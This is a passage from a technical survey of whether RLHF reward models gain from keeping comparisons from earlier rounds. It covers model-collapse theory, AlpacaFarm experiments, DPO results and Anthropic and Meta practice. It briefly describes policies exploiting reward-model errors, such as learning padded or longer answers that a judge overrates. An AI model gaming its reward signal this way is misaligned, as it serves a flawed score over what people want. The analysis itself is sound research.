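| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, pooled | Round 4, latest-only | Round 4, latest-only, size-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
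| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Latest-only training made every model worse. Giving it as much data as pooled training slowed the damage but didn't stop it, so the benefit of pooling doesn't come only from having more stories. The damage was much greater when the models wrote at a low sampling temperature, which favours the most likely words. At a temperature of 0.3, the smallest model's loss under latest-only training reached 5.82 by round 4 and 9.85 by round 10. Under pooled training, its loss was 1.75 in round 4.

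The small improvement under pooled training probably came from extra training, not from anything new in the generated stories. Each model made one pass through its data, so a model with four times as much data trained for four times as many steps. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data for three passes instead of one, the improvement by round 4 shrank from 0.28 to 0.12.

They found a similar pattern with a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Over eight rounds, its error stayed roughly constant with pooled data. With only the latest data, its error rose, mostly in the first round of training on generated shapes.

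Pooling was less successful with variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, trained on photographs of celebrity faces. Latest-only training eventually produced nearly the same face every time. Pooled training kept the main variation between faces, but the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses became rare in the generated images. The pooled model could still reconstruct glasses in a photograph it was given, which suggests that it could still represent them but generated them less often.

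### Why pooling limits the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. The true labels are y = x·w* plus noise of variance σ², where x has d features. Round 1 has T examples with true labels. Each later round reuses the same inputs, but the previous model supplies the labels, again with added noise. Let wᵢ be the model after round i and εᵢ the error that round i's label noise adds to a fit on that round alone. The argument then has four steps:

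1. Fitting to round i's labels alone gives wᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ, because the labels repeat the previous model's errors. In round 1 it gives w* + ε₁.
2. Latest-only training does exactly this, so the errors add up: wₙ = w* + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.
3. Because the inputs are the same in every round, the pooled fit is the average of the n separate fits. The first n − 1 of these average to wₙ₋₁, so wₙ = ((n − 1)/n) · wₙ₋₁ + (1/n) · (wₙ₋₁ + εₙ) = wₙ₋₁ + εₙ/n.
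4. Under pooled training, therefore, wₙ = w* + ε₁ + ε₂/2 + … + εₙ/n.

If the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, each εᵢ on its own gives an expected squared prediction error of V = σ²d/(T − d − 1). The noise in different rounds is independent, so the squared errors add:

- latest-only: n · V
- pooled: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · V, which is always below (π²/6) · V, or about 1.645V.

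The size-matched control falls between the two. Round n has n times as many labels as round 1, which divides the new noise variance by n, so the total is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) · V. This sum grows without limit, but only logarithmically. To keep the error bounded without old data, the number of new labels would have to grow faster, for example with the square of the round number. In simulations with categorical data, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) found that purely generated samples led to total collapse when their number grew in proportion to the round number, while quadratic growth kept the error bounded.

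Under pooled training, the first round of real labels accounts for at least 61% of the error, and the first two rounds together account for at least 76%. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis by Ott (2025) at the Technical University of Munich, extends the analysis to the case where each round has new inputs. Ott proves that the pooled model converges with probability 1, whereas the latest-only model moves ever further from the truth if there are at least three features. But the pooled model converges to a random limit that depends mostly on the noise in the early rounds, and more rounds of self-labelling can't bring it closer to w*.

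### A bounded error and a floor on the error

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They fit one model to a mixture of real data and data whose labels follow a different rule. If p is the share of the second kind, c² is the mean squared difference between the two rules, and the number of examples n is much larger than d, the error is about

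σ²d/n + p²c².

The fit is close to a weighted average of the two rules, so it differs from the true rule by a fraction p of the gap between them. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second. With σ² = c² = 1 and d = 100, the two terms are equal at a million examples if 1% of the data are synthetic, and at 10,000 if 10% are. Beyond that point, more of the same mixture helps little.

In Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the error levelled off in this way unless the synthetic share was close to zero. In their experiments with a GPT-2 model and generated stories, even moderate synthetic shares slowed the improvement from more data, and they expect the loss to level off eventually there too.

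Both results can be true at once. In the linear model, pooled training keeps the error between V and 1.645V, even as the pool grows without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call this avoiding collapse because the error stays bounded, while by the standard of Dohmatob and colleagues it is a collapse because adding data no longer reduces the error.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. The definitions include any increase in error, an unlimited increase in error, and a loss of rare cases. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it considered this a collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that pooling prevents collapse.

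Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that many of the worst predictions assume developers delete all their data after every round, which they consider unrealistic for pretraining. Schaeffer was a lead author of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so this isn't an independent assessment. The argument is weaker for reward models, since some developers may choose to train only on the latest data for the reasons given earlier.

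Dey and Donoho, who also co-authored the original paper, extend its result beyond linear regression in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). They prove that the same factors, n for latest-only training and at most π²/6 for pooled training, hold for a broad family of statistical models, including logistic regression, when each round has many examples. This is relevant to reward models because a Bradley–Terry reward model with a frozen network and a trainable final layer is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features.

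Dey and Donoho's proof assumes that the inputs come from the same distribution in every round. They expect it to extend easily to inputs that change, but in RLHF the inputs change in response to the model, which is a harder case. They also simulated a rule that draws a fixed-size random sample from all past data, much like the sampling rule for preference comparisons. This rule produced higher error than pooled training but far lower error than latest-only training. After 100 rounds, they couldn't tell whether the error had levelled off or was still rising slowly.

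Later papers have narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that pooling works under certain structural conditions, even as the synthetic share of the data approaches 100%. But it also constructs cases in which a model that would learn the true distribution from real data collapses rapidly under pooled training. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) warns that if developers select features before fitting a model and drop one that matters, keeping old data in the later fit can't make up for it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) still reports disagreement among researchers over whether pooling prevents collapse or only delays it.

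### When people label every round

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is trained with responses as inputs and people's choices as labels, so a new round's labels don't repeat the old reward model's errors. In the linear example, fitting to round i alone gives w* + εᵢ instead of wᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ.

The table shows how much this changes for d = 100, T = 1,000 and σ² = 1, which give V = 0.111. The comparison is an illustrative calculation, not a published result. In every case, people supply the round 1 labels.

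| Labels after round 1 | Training data | Error, round 1 | Error, round 5 | Error, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the previous model | Latest round | 0.111 | 0.556 | 2.225 |
| From the previous model | Latest round, size-matched | 0.111 | 0.254 | 0.400 |
| From the previous model | All rounds | 0.111 | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| From people | Latest round | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| From people | All rounds | 0.111 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

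The rows with human labels use new inputs in each round and the others reuse the same inputs, but almost all of the improvement comes from the human labels. With new inputs, Ott's formula gives 0.160 instead of 0.163 for pooled self-labelling in round 5. If people labelled the same inputs again each time, the pooled error would be 0.022 instead of 0.020.

With human labels, latest-only training wastes information, but errors don't build up from round to round. Pooling still reduces the error by a factor of more than five by round 5. This gain comes from having five times as much data, and developers would get about the same gain by collecting 5,000 comparisons at once. The calculation also assumes that a single rule w* fits every round, which favours pooling. That assumption fails if the reward model is misspecified or the raters' judgements drift.

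The collapse results are therefore not evidence that training a reward model on only the latest human comparisons will degrade it. Such training can still overshoot, as the earlier examples with negative feedback showed, but for a different reason. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave human filtering of generated data, "as done in RLHF", to future work.

Human labels don't always fully prevent one model's errors from passing to the next. If raters ask an AI assistant for help judging long or technical answers, some of the assistant's errors are likely to end up in the labels. Developers may also start each round's reward model from the latest policy's weights instead of a fixed checkpoint, in which case the reward model inherits errors from the policy.

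### When an AI judge supplies the labels

Developers can also ask an AI model to choose between responses. Whether errors then build up depends on where the judge comes from.

An AI judge that stays the same throughout the loop doesn't learn from the reward model's mistakes, but its own biases appear in every round, and neither latest-only nor pooled training removes them. The formula from Dohmatob and colleagues shows when the judge's labels are worth adding to human ones. With 1,000 human labels, 4,000 AI labels and the numbers used in the table above, the human labels alone give an error of 0.111. All 5,000 together give about 0.020 + 0.64c², where c is the judge's typical bias, measured in standard deviations of the label noise. Adding the AI labels therefore reduces the error if c is below 0.38.

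With ten times as many labels of both kinds, the bias has to be below 0.11. The more human labels developers have, the more accurate an AI judge must be to improve on them. The same calculation applies to old human labels that no longer match current preferences, because Dohmatob and colleagues treat any data with a different distribution from the real data as synthetic.

The collapse results apply most directly when the previous round's reward model labels the new comparisons. Training on only the latest data then discards the human labels, which all come from the first round, and the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Pooling the data from all rounds keeps the human labels, but they make up a smaller share of it each round.

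In the linear model, training on round 1's human labels plus the newest self-generated ones works better than either pooling or discarding the earlier data. The error in round 5 is 0.148, compared with 0.163 for pooling. Training on the human labels alone lowers it to 0.111, because the reward model's own labels add noise and no information. In a large network, self-labelling might still help by smoothing out an overfitted first model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a model's own predictions reduced overfitting at first but caused underfitting after more rounds.

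Of these experiments, Dey and Donoho's come closest to a self-labelled reward model. They repeatedly fitted logistic regressions to earlier models' labels, using four small tabular datasets and, separately, image features from pretrained networks. With the image features, test loss rose under both rules, but more slowly with pooled data. These were ordinary classification tasks, so there was no policy whose training could exploit the model's errors.

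Self-labelling also makes the usual signs of convergence uninformative. When a reward model supplies its own labels, refitting to them returns the same model, so every reward model is a stable point in the terms of performative prediction. Its loss on new comparisons is as low as the randomness in the labels allows, even if it disagrees with people. Developers can detect that disagreement only with human judgements kept out of the training loop.

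### Mixing human and self-generated labels

A few new human labels in each round make a large difference to the error. Suppose people supply all the labels in round 1, and the previous model supplies a share α of the labels in every later round. In the simple case of estimating a mean, this is the linear feedback example from the previous section with s = α. Each refit on the latest data keeps a fraction α of the old error and adds new noise. The table, again an illustrative calculation, gives the expected squared error in round 5 as a multiple of the round 1 error.

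| Share of labels from the previous model | Latest-only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 3.43 | 1.18 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 1.46 |

As in that example, for any fixed share below 100%, the error levels off under latest-only training and eventually falls to zero under pooled training. When the share is below 50%, the pooled error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, as it would with human labels only. At 90%, it falls only as n^−0.2, so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds.

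*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves the corresponding result for repeatedly fitting a normal distribution to accumulated data. Any fixed share of real data in each round is enough for convergence, and so is a share that shrinks slowly enough. The fit converges at the best possible rate as long as models generate less than half of each new batch, and convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as the generated share approaches 100%. In experiments with an image generator, the effect of varying the share of real data broadly matched the theory.

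These results give developers who combine human and AI feedback a reason to record who or what produced each label. They could then keep every valid human comparison and drop or down-weight old AI labels. The three data rules can't do this if they sort comparisons only by age. Dohmatob and colleagues found that the best weight for biased labels approaches zero as the amount of real data grows, at least in their linear model.

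### Self-rewarding models

In a self-rewarding loop, the same language model writes the responses and judges them, and each round of training changes both abilities. This adds two problems that the linear examples leave out.

One difference from the linear model is that training pushes the policy toward responses the judge overrates. In the linear model, new errors come from random noise and are as likely to be positive as negative. But if the judge overrates padding, the policy learns to pad its answers, and the judge then prefers the padded answers in the next round's comparisons, where human raters would have marked them down. Keeping round 1's human comparisons may not help much, because few of the responses in them contain padding.

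The other problem is how the judge turns its scores into labels. The bounds for pooled training assume that new labels are random draws from the previous model's predictions, so a judge that scores one response a point higher than another should prefer it in about 73% of comparisons. A judge that always picks the higher-scoring response violates this assumption.

Suppose people compare this pair in round 1 and choose the better response 73% of the time. In each of the next four rounds, the judge labels the pair as many times as people did and always chooses the better response. With pooled training, the better response then wins 95% of the comparisons, and its fitted lead grows from 1 point to 2.9. During policy optimisation, this has the same effect on the pair as making the KL penalty almost three times weaker. With latest-only training, the reward model is trained only on the judge's unanimous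 labels from round 2 onward, so the fitted lead keeps growing for as long as training continues.

The language-model experiments at a temperature of 0.3 showed a similar effect, since favouring the most likely words also exaggerates a model's existing preferences. Pooling largely prevented the damage in those experiments, but the original stories still made up a quarter of the data in round 4. Developers of a self-rewarding model can avoid the exaggeration by sampling the judge's labels or by training on its estimated probabilities. They still need people to compare some of the latest responses in order to correct the judge's biases.

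## What the controlled comparison of the options found

Neural reward models don't meet the assumptions of the theories covered so far, so only experiments can show how much old comparisons help. In the most direct test, Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF under each data rule and kept the rest of the loop the same. Pooled training produced the best policies. But by the last round it also gave the reward model four times as many comparisons as latest-only training, so the advantage may come more from the amount of data than from its age.

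### The set-up

The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 built for simulating human feedback. The policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, which the researchers first fine-tuned on example answers. The reward models had 70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in some others. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the raters.

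Each round followed the loop set out earlier, with 1,000 instructions, five passes over the reward model's training data and 6,000 PPO steps. In the comparison of data rules, every round's policy started again from the supervised model. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the trained reward model and the gold one.

Most configurations had eight random seeds, but latest-only training had four because computing power was limited. One seed took about 35 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, plus about 18 hours for the gold scoring.

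Wolf and colleagues plot the gold score against the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model, measured in nats. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long. At that length, a divergence of 200 nats means each token is, on average, about 2.2 times as likely under the trained policy as under the supervised model. At 50 nats, it is about 1.2 times as likely.

### Scores under each data rule

After a single round, the gold score collapsed below zero at distances beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those distances under every data rule. Collecting fresh comparisons therefore prevented the worst failures whether or not the developers kept the old ones.

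Pooled training had the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Equal sampling, which keeps the training set at 1,000 comparisons drawn from all rounds, did slightly better than latest-only training. The ranking was the same in round 2. Wolf and colleagues say in their introduction that pooling "dramatically outperforms" the alternatives, but in their results they say only that the other two rules "do not quite match" it. Pooling's lead is more reliable than the gap between equal sampling and latest-only training, which is small enough to be chance, especially since one of those two had only four seeds.

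For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four, whichever method was used. Accumulating preference data would alone make the gains shrink somewhat, because the pool doubles in round 2 but grows by only a third in round 4. That can't be the whole explanation if the gains also shrank for methods that used a constant amount of data.

Latest-only training did better here than the earlier examples might suggest. In the length example, latest-only training with a weak KL penalty swung between two extremes forever. Here the penalty was only 0.0001, yet Wolf and colleagues report that the final round outperformed the earlier ones. An average gold score could still hide a swing in one feature, such as length, and four rounds are too few to rule out slower oscillations.

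Pooling did better than latest-only training even though misspecification should favour latest-only training, and a reward model with 70 million parameters is unlikely to match the preferences of one a hundred times its size. Pooling probably did better because 1,000 comparisons give a noisy fit, and reducing that noise helped more than avoiding a compromise between rounds would have. With 100,000 comparisons per round, the noise would be much smaller but the compromise would do just as much harm, so the ranking could change.

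### Combining reward models from different rounds

The researchers also tried using the old reward models to carry information forward. They optimised the policy against the mean of all the models' scores, the lowest score, or the score from a single model made by averaging their parameters.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these matched pooled training. Taking the mean was not significantly better than using the newest reward model alone. Averaging parameters did about as well as taking the mean, except for some difference at medium KL. Up to about 50 nats, all the methods, including pooled training, performed similarly, so developers who stop optimising that early would gain little from any of them.

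With 160-million-parameter reward models, every method scored higher. The mean and the minimum improved most and came close to pooled training by round 4. The minimum did well even though each model's scores include an arbitrary constant. Old reward models therefore seem to retain much of the information in the old comparisons, provided each model is good enough to begin with. The experiment covered only two model sizes, both small by current standards, so it can't show whether the gap would close completely with larger models.

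### How much of the advantage is volume

Equal sampling and pooled training both give every round the same share of the data, so they differ mainly in how many comparisons they use. Latest-only training and equal sampling use the same number of comparisons but draw them from different policies. The table arranges the round 4 results by these two factors.

| Source of the comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | 4,000 comparisons |
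|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | Latest-only: lowest score | Not tested |
| Equal shares from four rounds | Equal sampling: slightly higher | Pooled: highest |

Changing the source of the data at a fixed size made little difference, but quadrupling the size made a clear difference. Most of pooling's advantage therefore seems to come from having more data. Wolf and colleagues also lean towards this explanation, connecting the result to the earlier finding that more training data reduces overoptimisation.

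More comparisons also mean more training steps. With five passes and 32 comparisons per step, the reward model takes about 156 steps on 1,000 comparisons and 625 on 4,000. However, Gao and colleagues tested whether extra steps help by themselves and found that four passes over the same data gave no improvement in gold score over one pass. One pass over four times as much data did substantially better.

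They also found that reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold is probably not universal. Reward models trained on 1,000 comparisons clearly helped in the AlpacaFarm experiments, and Aouad and colleagues' proposed law fitted their results closely from 600 comparisons upward. If the threshold did apply here, latest-only training and equal sampling would never reach it, while pooled training would reach it in round 2. We could then infer little from the controlled comparison about developers who collect more data per round.

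Their theory also gives a rough idea of what volume alone could do. When the policy can move as far as it likes, the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the spread of quality across responses, M is the number of comparisons and p is the probability that any given response is relevant to a prompt. A low p means that comparisons made for one prompt teach little about others. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by 9% if p = 1, by 20% if p = 0.01 and by 41% if p = 0.001. Volume could thus account for a large advantage, but only if comparisons generalise poorly between prompts. The formula is an upper limit for data from a fixed source, so it can't predict the scores in the AlpacaFarm experiments.

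The number of distinct instructions seems to matter less. As written, the algorithm reuses the same 1,000 instructions in every round, so a random sample can include one instruction several times and miss another. Sampling 250 comparisons independently from each of the four rounds covers about 684 instructions. Wolf and colleagues also tried a version that includes every instruction exactly once, and it did only slightly better between 100 and 250 nats.

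Testing the remaining combination in the table would be more informative. In round 4, the latest policy could write four pairs of responses to each instruction, giving 4,000 new comparisons on the same instructions as the pooled set. If a reward model trained on them did as well as the pooled one, the pooled set's advantage would come from its volume. If it did worse, the older responses would be contributing something that more data from the latest policy can't replace. If it did better, the old comparisons would be making the fit worse. Because a simulated rater supplies the labels, this test would take few resources beyond those needed for the existing runs.

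Developers who pay for human labels already own the 3,000 old comparisons, whereas collecting 3,000 more from the latest policy would quadruple the cost of the round. For them, pooling is worthwhile even if it helps only by adding more data, as long as the old labels are still correct. But the benefit should shrink as rounds get larger. With p = 0.001, quadrupling the data raises the ceiling by 41% when starting from 1,000 comparisons, but by only 12% when starting from 100,000.

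### Restarted policies and a constant rater

Restarting the policy from the supervised model may favour pooled training. Early in round 4, the policy's responses resemble those in round 1's comparisons, and they resemble those in the newest comparisons only later. A pooled reward model has trained on both kinds, whereas a latest-only reward model has to extrapolate from heavily optimised responses to ordinary ones. Its mistakes on ordinary responses can send the policy in the wrong direction from the start.

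The size of this effect is unclear. If it were large, equal sampling should have beaten latest-only training by more than it did, since a quarter of the comparisons in equal sampling come from the supervised model. But those 250 comparisons may be too few to teach the reward model much about ordinary responses. Pooling's lead was clearest at medium distances, but that doesn't show how large the effect is either. All the policies start from the same model with the same score, so a gap can appear only after they have moved some distance from it.

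If the policy instead continued from the previous round's policy, it would start among the responses in the newest comparisons, and the older comparisons might matter less. Wolf and colleagues tested such policies only with reward models trained on sampled data, so they didn't compare pooled and latest-only training in this setting. In these runs, policies that had overoptimised did not recover, and their mean gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Their outputs had also become less varied, which left later rounds less room to improve.

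A compromise, which starts each policy from an interpolation between the parameters of the previous round's initial and final policies, worked better. Scores improved steadily from round to round, and more so with the larger reward model, but stayed below those of restarted policies. Strongly overoptimised seeds did not recover under this method either.

Another feature of the algorithm may make the newest comparisons less useful than they would be in practice. Each round collects responses from the policy that the previous round's optimisation produced. Round 1's optimisation continued past the point where the gold score collapsed. If round 2's comparisons come from the end of that run, the latest-only reward model has to learn what a good response is from pairs of bad ones. Developers who monitor response quality would normally stop earlier and collect comparisons from a better policy.

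The gold reward model also stays fixed, so the experiment can't show how much harm pooling does when old labels go out of date. If the raters' preferences changed just before round 4, three quarters of the pooled comparisons would reflect their old preferences.

### Low discrepancy despite lower scores

Latest-only training had the lowest gold scores of the three data rules, although one result seems to favour it. Wolf and colleagues measured how differently the trained and gold reward models distribute their scores, and found that this discrepancy was consistently low in round 4 under latest-only training.

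Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first rescale each reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then use a similarity function k, which is close to 1 for two nearly equal scores and close to 0 for two distant ones, and calculate

MMD² = average k(trained, trained) + average k(gold, gold) − 2 · average k(trained, gold).

If both sets of scores have the same distribution, the three averages cancel out. The researchers chose this measure because comparing mean scores can miss differences among the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most.

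But the MMD compares the two sets of scores without matching them response by response. Suppose the gold reward model gives three responses scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the trained one gives them 3, 2 and 1. The two distributions are identical, although the trained model ranks every pair incorrectly. Rescaling also removes any constant error, so the MMD doesn't change if the trained reward model overrates every response by three points, even though such overrating is a typical sign of overoptimisation.

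By contrast, the gap between the mean scores closed fastest over the rounds with pooled data, more slowly with equal sampling and slowest with latest-only data.

A low MMD fits the argument that the newest comparisons are closest to what the policy will write. With pooled data, the MMD fell as the policy approached the kinds of response in the training set and rose again as it moved beyond them. A reward model trained only on the latest comparisons might match the distribution of gold scores well for responses like those in its training set but still rank many of them wrongly, because it has only 1,000 comparisons to learn from. The MMD is also calculated on each policy's own responses, so two data rules can have different MMDs partly because their policies write different responses.

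### Other experiments with reward models

A larger experiment includes a control that the AlpacaFarm comparison lacks, although it doesn't test dropping old data. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind with a simulated rater based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. One of their methods, periodic RLHF, is pooled training. It collects 25,600 comparisons from the current policy, retrains the reward model from its starting checkpoint on all comparisons so far, and restarts the policy. Their baseline, offline RLHF, uses the same total number of comparisons but takes them all from the initial policy.

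Since the amount of data is equal, any difference must come from which policies wrote the responses and how often the developers retrained. Asghari and colleagues describe periodic retraining as a known improvement over the baseline and say the improvement grows as the rounds get shorter. This agrees with the AlpacaFarm finding that repeated collection helps, and it suggests that a comparison of new responses can be more useful than another comparison of old ones. It doesn't show whether the old comparisons are worth keeping once there are new ones.

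The online method updates the existing reward model after every batch of 64 comparisons, using only that batch, and then updates the policy. It doesn't return to earlier batches, so their influence remains only in the reward model's parameters. Combined with a technique for choosing informative pairs of responses, this method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF with 200,000.

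Discarding comparisons after a single use can thus work very well if the reward model keeps its parameters. This doesn't contradict the AlpacaFarm result, because there a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons starts from scratch each round. Asghari and colleagues did not report a version that also replays old comparisons, so their results don't show whether replay would have helped further. Earlier online methods tended to collapse after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive constant to the policy's training signal, without bringing back old data, which suggests that forgetting by the reward model was not the main cause.

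### Evidence from direct preference optimisation

Most other comparisons use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. In DPO, old pairs directly change the probabilities of responses that the policy may no longer write, whereas in ordinary RLHF they are used only to train the reward model. DPO results are therefore indirect evidence about reward models.

The closest of them trains a model to solve mathematics problems over several rounds. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compares training on attempts from the current model alone with training on a mixture of 20 attempts from the current model and 10 from the previous round's. The mixture gave considerably better final performance. The share of correct attempts rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. A problem that the model always solves yields no pair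 of a right and a wrong answer, and an older model supplies more varied attempts, including more mistakes. This supports keeping some of the earlier data, though the researchers drew new attempts from an old model and did not reuse old comparisons.

*AIR* (2025) uses four pairs per instruction in every condition, so the amount of data is equal. The responses in the pairs came from the model in training, from other models, or from both. The best condition paired one response from the model in training with each of four responses from other models. It scored 2.56 points higher than using only the model's own responses and 1.38 points higher than using only other models' responses. So the source of the responses can matter even when the amount of data doesn't change. The AlpacaFarm comparison showed this only weakly.

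The pairs that performed best in *AIR* also combine responses from two sources. The theoretical guarantee for pooled training requires a similar kind of pair, a comparison with a reference response, which a standard loop doesn't collect.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) likewise found that a balanced mixture of the model's own responses and other responses beat either source alone. The two sources were nearly equal. In one setting, the model's own responses led to a score of 15.17% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the others to 14.23%. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) argues that the value of diverse responses depends on timing, and that they are crucial early, when the model first acquires the preferences. However, the additional responses in all three of these papers did not come from earlier rounds of the same loop. They may have helped because other models wrote better or more varied answers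 than an earlier version of the policy would have.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that a pool of responses from many stages of training cannot replace fresh ones. They compared policies that train on their own current responses with policies that train on a fixed dataset. The policies that trained on their own responses generally did better at equal KL divergence on all four datasets. To test whether the reason was that a changing policy produces a wider range of responses, they shuffled together all the responses from such a run and trained a new policy on this fixed pool. This barely helped, except perhaps on one dataset of chatbot conversations.

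That result is evidence against relying on coverage alone, but not against training a reward model on pooled data, which always includes comparisons from the current policy. Tang and colleagues also found little correlation between how accurately a policy classifies preference pairs and how well it writes. Data that teach a DPO policy to tell good responses from bad ones may therefore not teach it to produce good ones. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model only has to tell good responses from bad ones, so old comparisons may be more useful there.

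*AIPO* (2024) varied the number of rounds while keeping the total number of preference pairs constant. More rounds with fewer pairs in each gave higher peak performance and more stable training. This favours frequent collection over large batches and matches the benefit of shorter rounds that Asghari and colleagues describe. However, *AIPO* did not compare keeping old pairs with dropping them. Repeated rounds also made the model rely more on longer answers to win comparisons. Old pairs could counteract this only if their labels penalised excessive length.

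## What developers report doing with data from earlier rounds

In their published recipes, Anthropic and Meta kept old comparisons when they retrained their reward models. These reports are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because a new model version usually came with new comparisons, prompts and training settings together. Developers choose separately which old data to use for the policy. Meta, for example, has kept every old comparison for the reward model while training the policy mainly on recent data.

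### Reward-model data and policy data

Reward-model data are the comparisons developers use to train the reward model to score responses. Policy data are the prompts, responses or pairs they use to train the language model itself.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its Llama 3 models in six rounds. In each round, it trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time. It trained the policy with DPO, mainly on the latest batches, because those pairs better matched the responses of the policy being trained.

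An old comparison can be useful for training the reward model but harmful for fine-tuning the policy. Suppose raters preferred answer A to answer B in round 1, and the policy now writes answers better than both. The reward model can still learn from the pair because A is still better than B. But if developers fine-tune the policy to imitate A, they teach it to write worse answers than it already does.

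DPO doesn't fully avoid this problem. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but the pair contains no information about the better answers the policy now writes. At the start of training, every pair also has the same weight in the update, even if the policy would rarely produce either response. Meta added a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, so training on old pairs would have pulled the policy toward old answers.

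With PPO, the policy writes its own responses throughout training, so the only policy data that developers can carry over are the prompts.

The sections of the Llama 3 report that describe this recipe give a reason for the split but don't compare it with the alternatives. Meta also made the prompts more complex as the models improved, so old and new batches differed in both prompts and responses.

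### Anthropic's comparison at equal size

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's use of pooled training in an early chat assistant project. The researchers had found that reward models became less reliable at high scores, and they blamed a lack of comparisons between good responses. They therefore had crowdworkers compare responses from the latest policies, mixed these comparisons with the existing ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks.

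The helpfulness data came from three sources:

- 44,000 "base" comparisons of responses from a model that had not yet been through RLHF
- 52,000 comparisons of responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16
- 22,000 "online" comparisons of responses from the successive RLHF policies

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the online data. But these policies also had about 20% more training data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a second test with both held constant. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on a mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each source, then trained a policy against each. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixture's reward model.

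Newer comparisons were therefore more useful than the base comparisons they replaced, which agrees with the later result of Asghari and colleagues. Neither study trained a reward model on the newest data alone, though Anthropic had enough online comparisons to run that test with about half as much training data.

The policies in the equal-size test also trained on different prompts, because most of each policy's prompts came from its reward model's comparisons. The crowdworkers had changed over the project too, and the researchers thought the workers' quality had probably improved. Some of the mixture's advantage may therefore come from better prompts or better labels.

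The final reward model, trained on all three sources, correctly predicted 74% of the base comparisons in its test data, 70% of the best-of-several comparisons and 67% of the online ones. The researchers attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart. Dilution could also have contributed, because online comparisons made up only 19% of the helpfulness data, but the two explanations cannot be separated without a reward model trained on online comparisons alone.

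### Pooling at Meta

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) states that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on responses from a newer policy, so Meta gathered fresh comparisons before each new round of tuning. Meta trained the final helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, along with samples of its safety comparisons and of public datasets.

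The public datasets contained responses from other models and sources, so they were even less similar to the policy's responses than Meta's own old comparisons were. Meta used these datasets to get started and kept them because it saw no harm from them in its experiments. It thought they might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit. This is a reason to keep old data even when its responses are very different from the current policy's, but Meta presents the benefit as a possibility, not a measured effect.

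New batches also contained responses from older models. Anthropic deployed snapshots from several rounds at once to keep the responses varied. Meta generated responses for the next batch with both the new and previous versions of Llama 2, which also let it check that the new version had not become worse. For Llama 3, raters compared responses from two models and sometimes improved the better response by editing it. The edited response ranked above both originals.

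A developer who trains only on the latest batch may therefore still have some of the variety that old comparisons would provide. An edited response could also be the good reference response that the guarantee for pooled training requires.

### Four batches from a chat product

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each reward model started from Llama 3.1's weights and trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in each batch that four successive reward models predicted correctly. Annotators made these comparisons by judging responses in existing conversations. All dates are in 2024.

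| Data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
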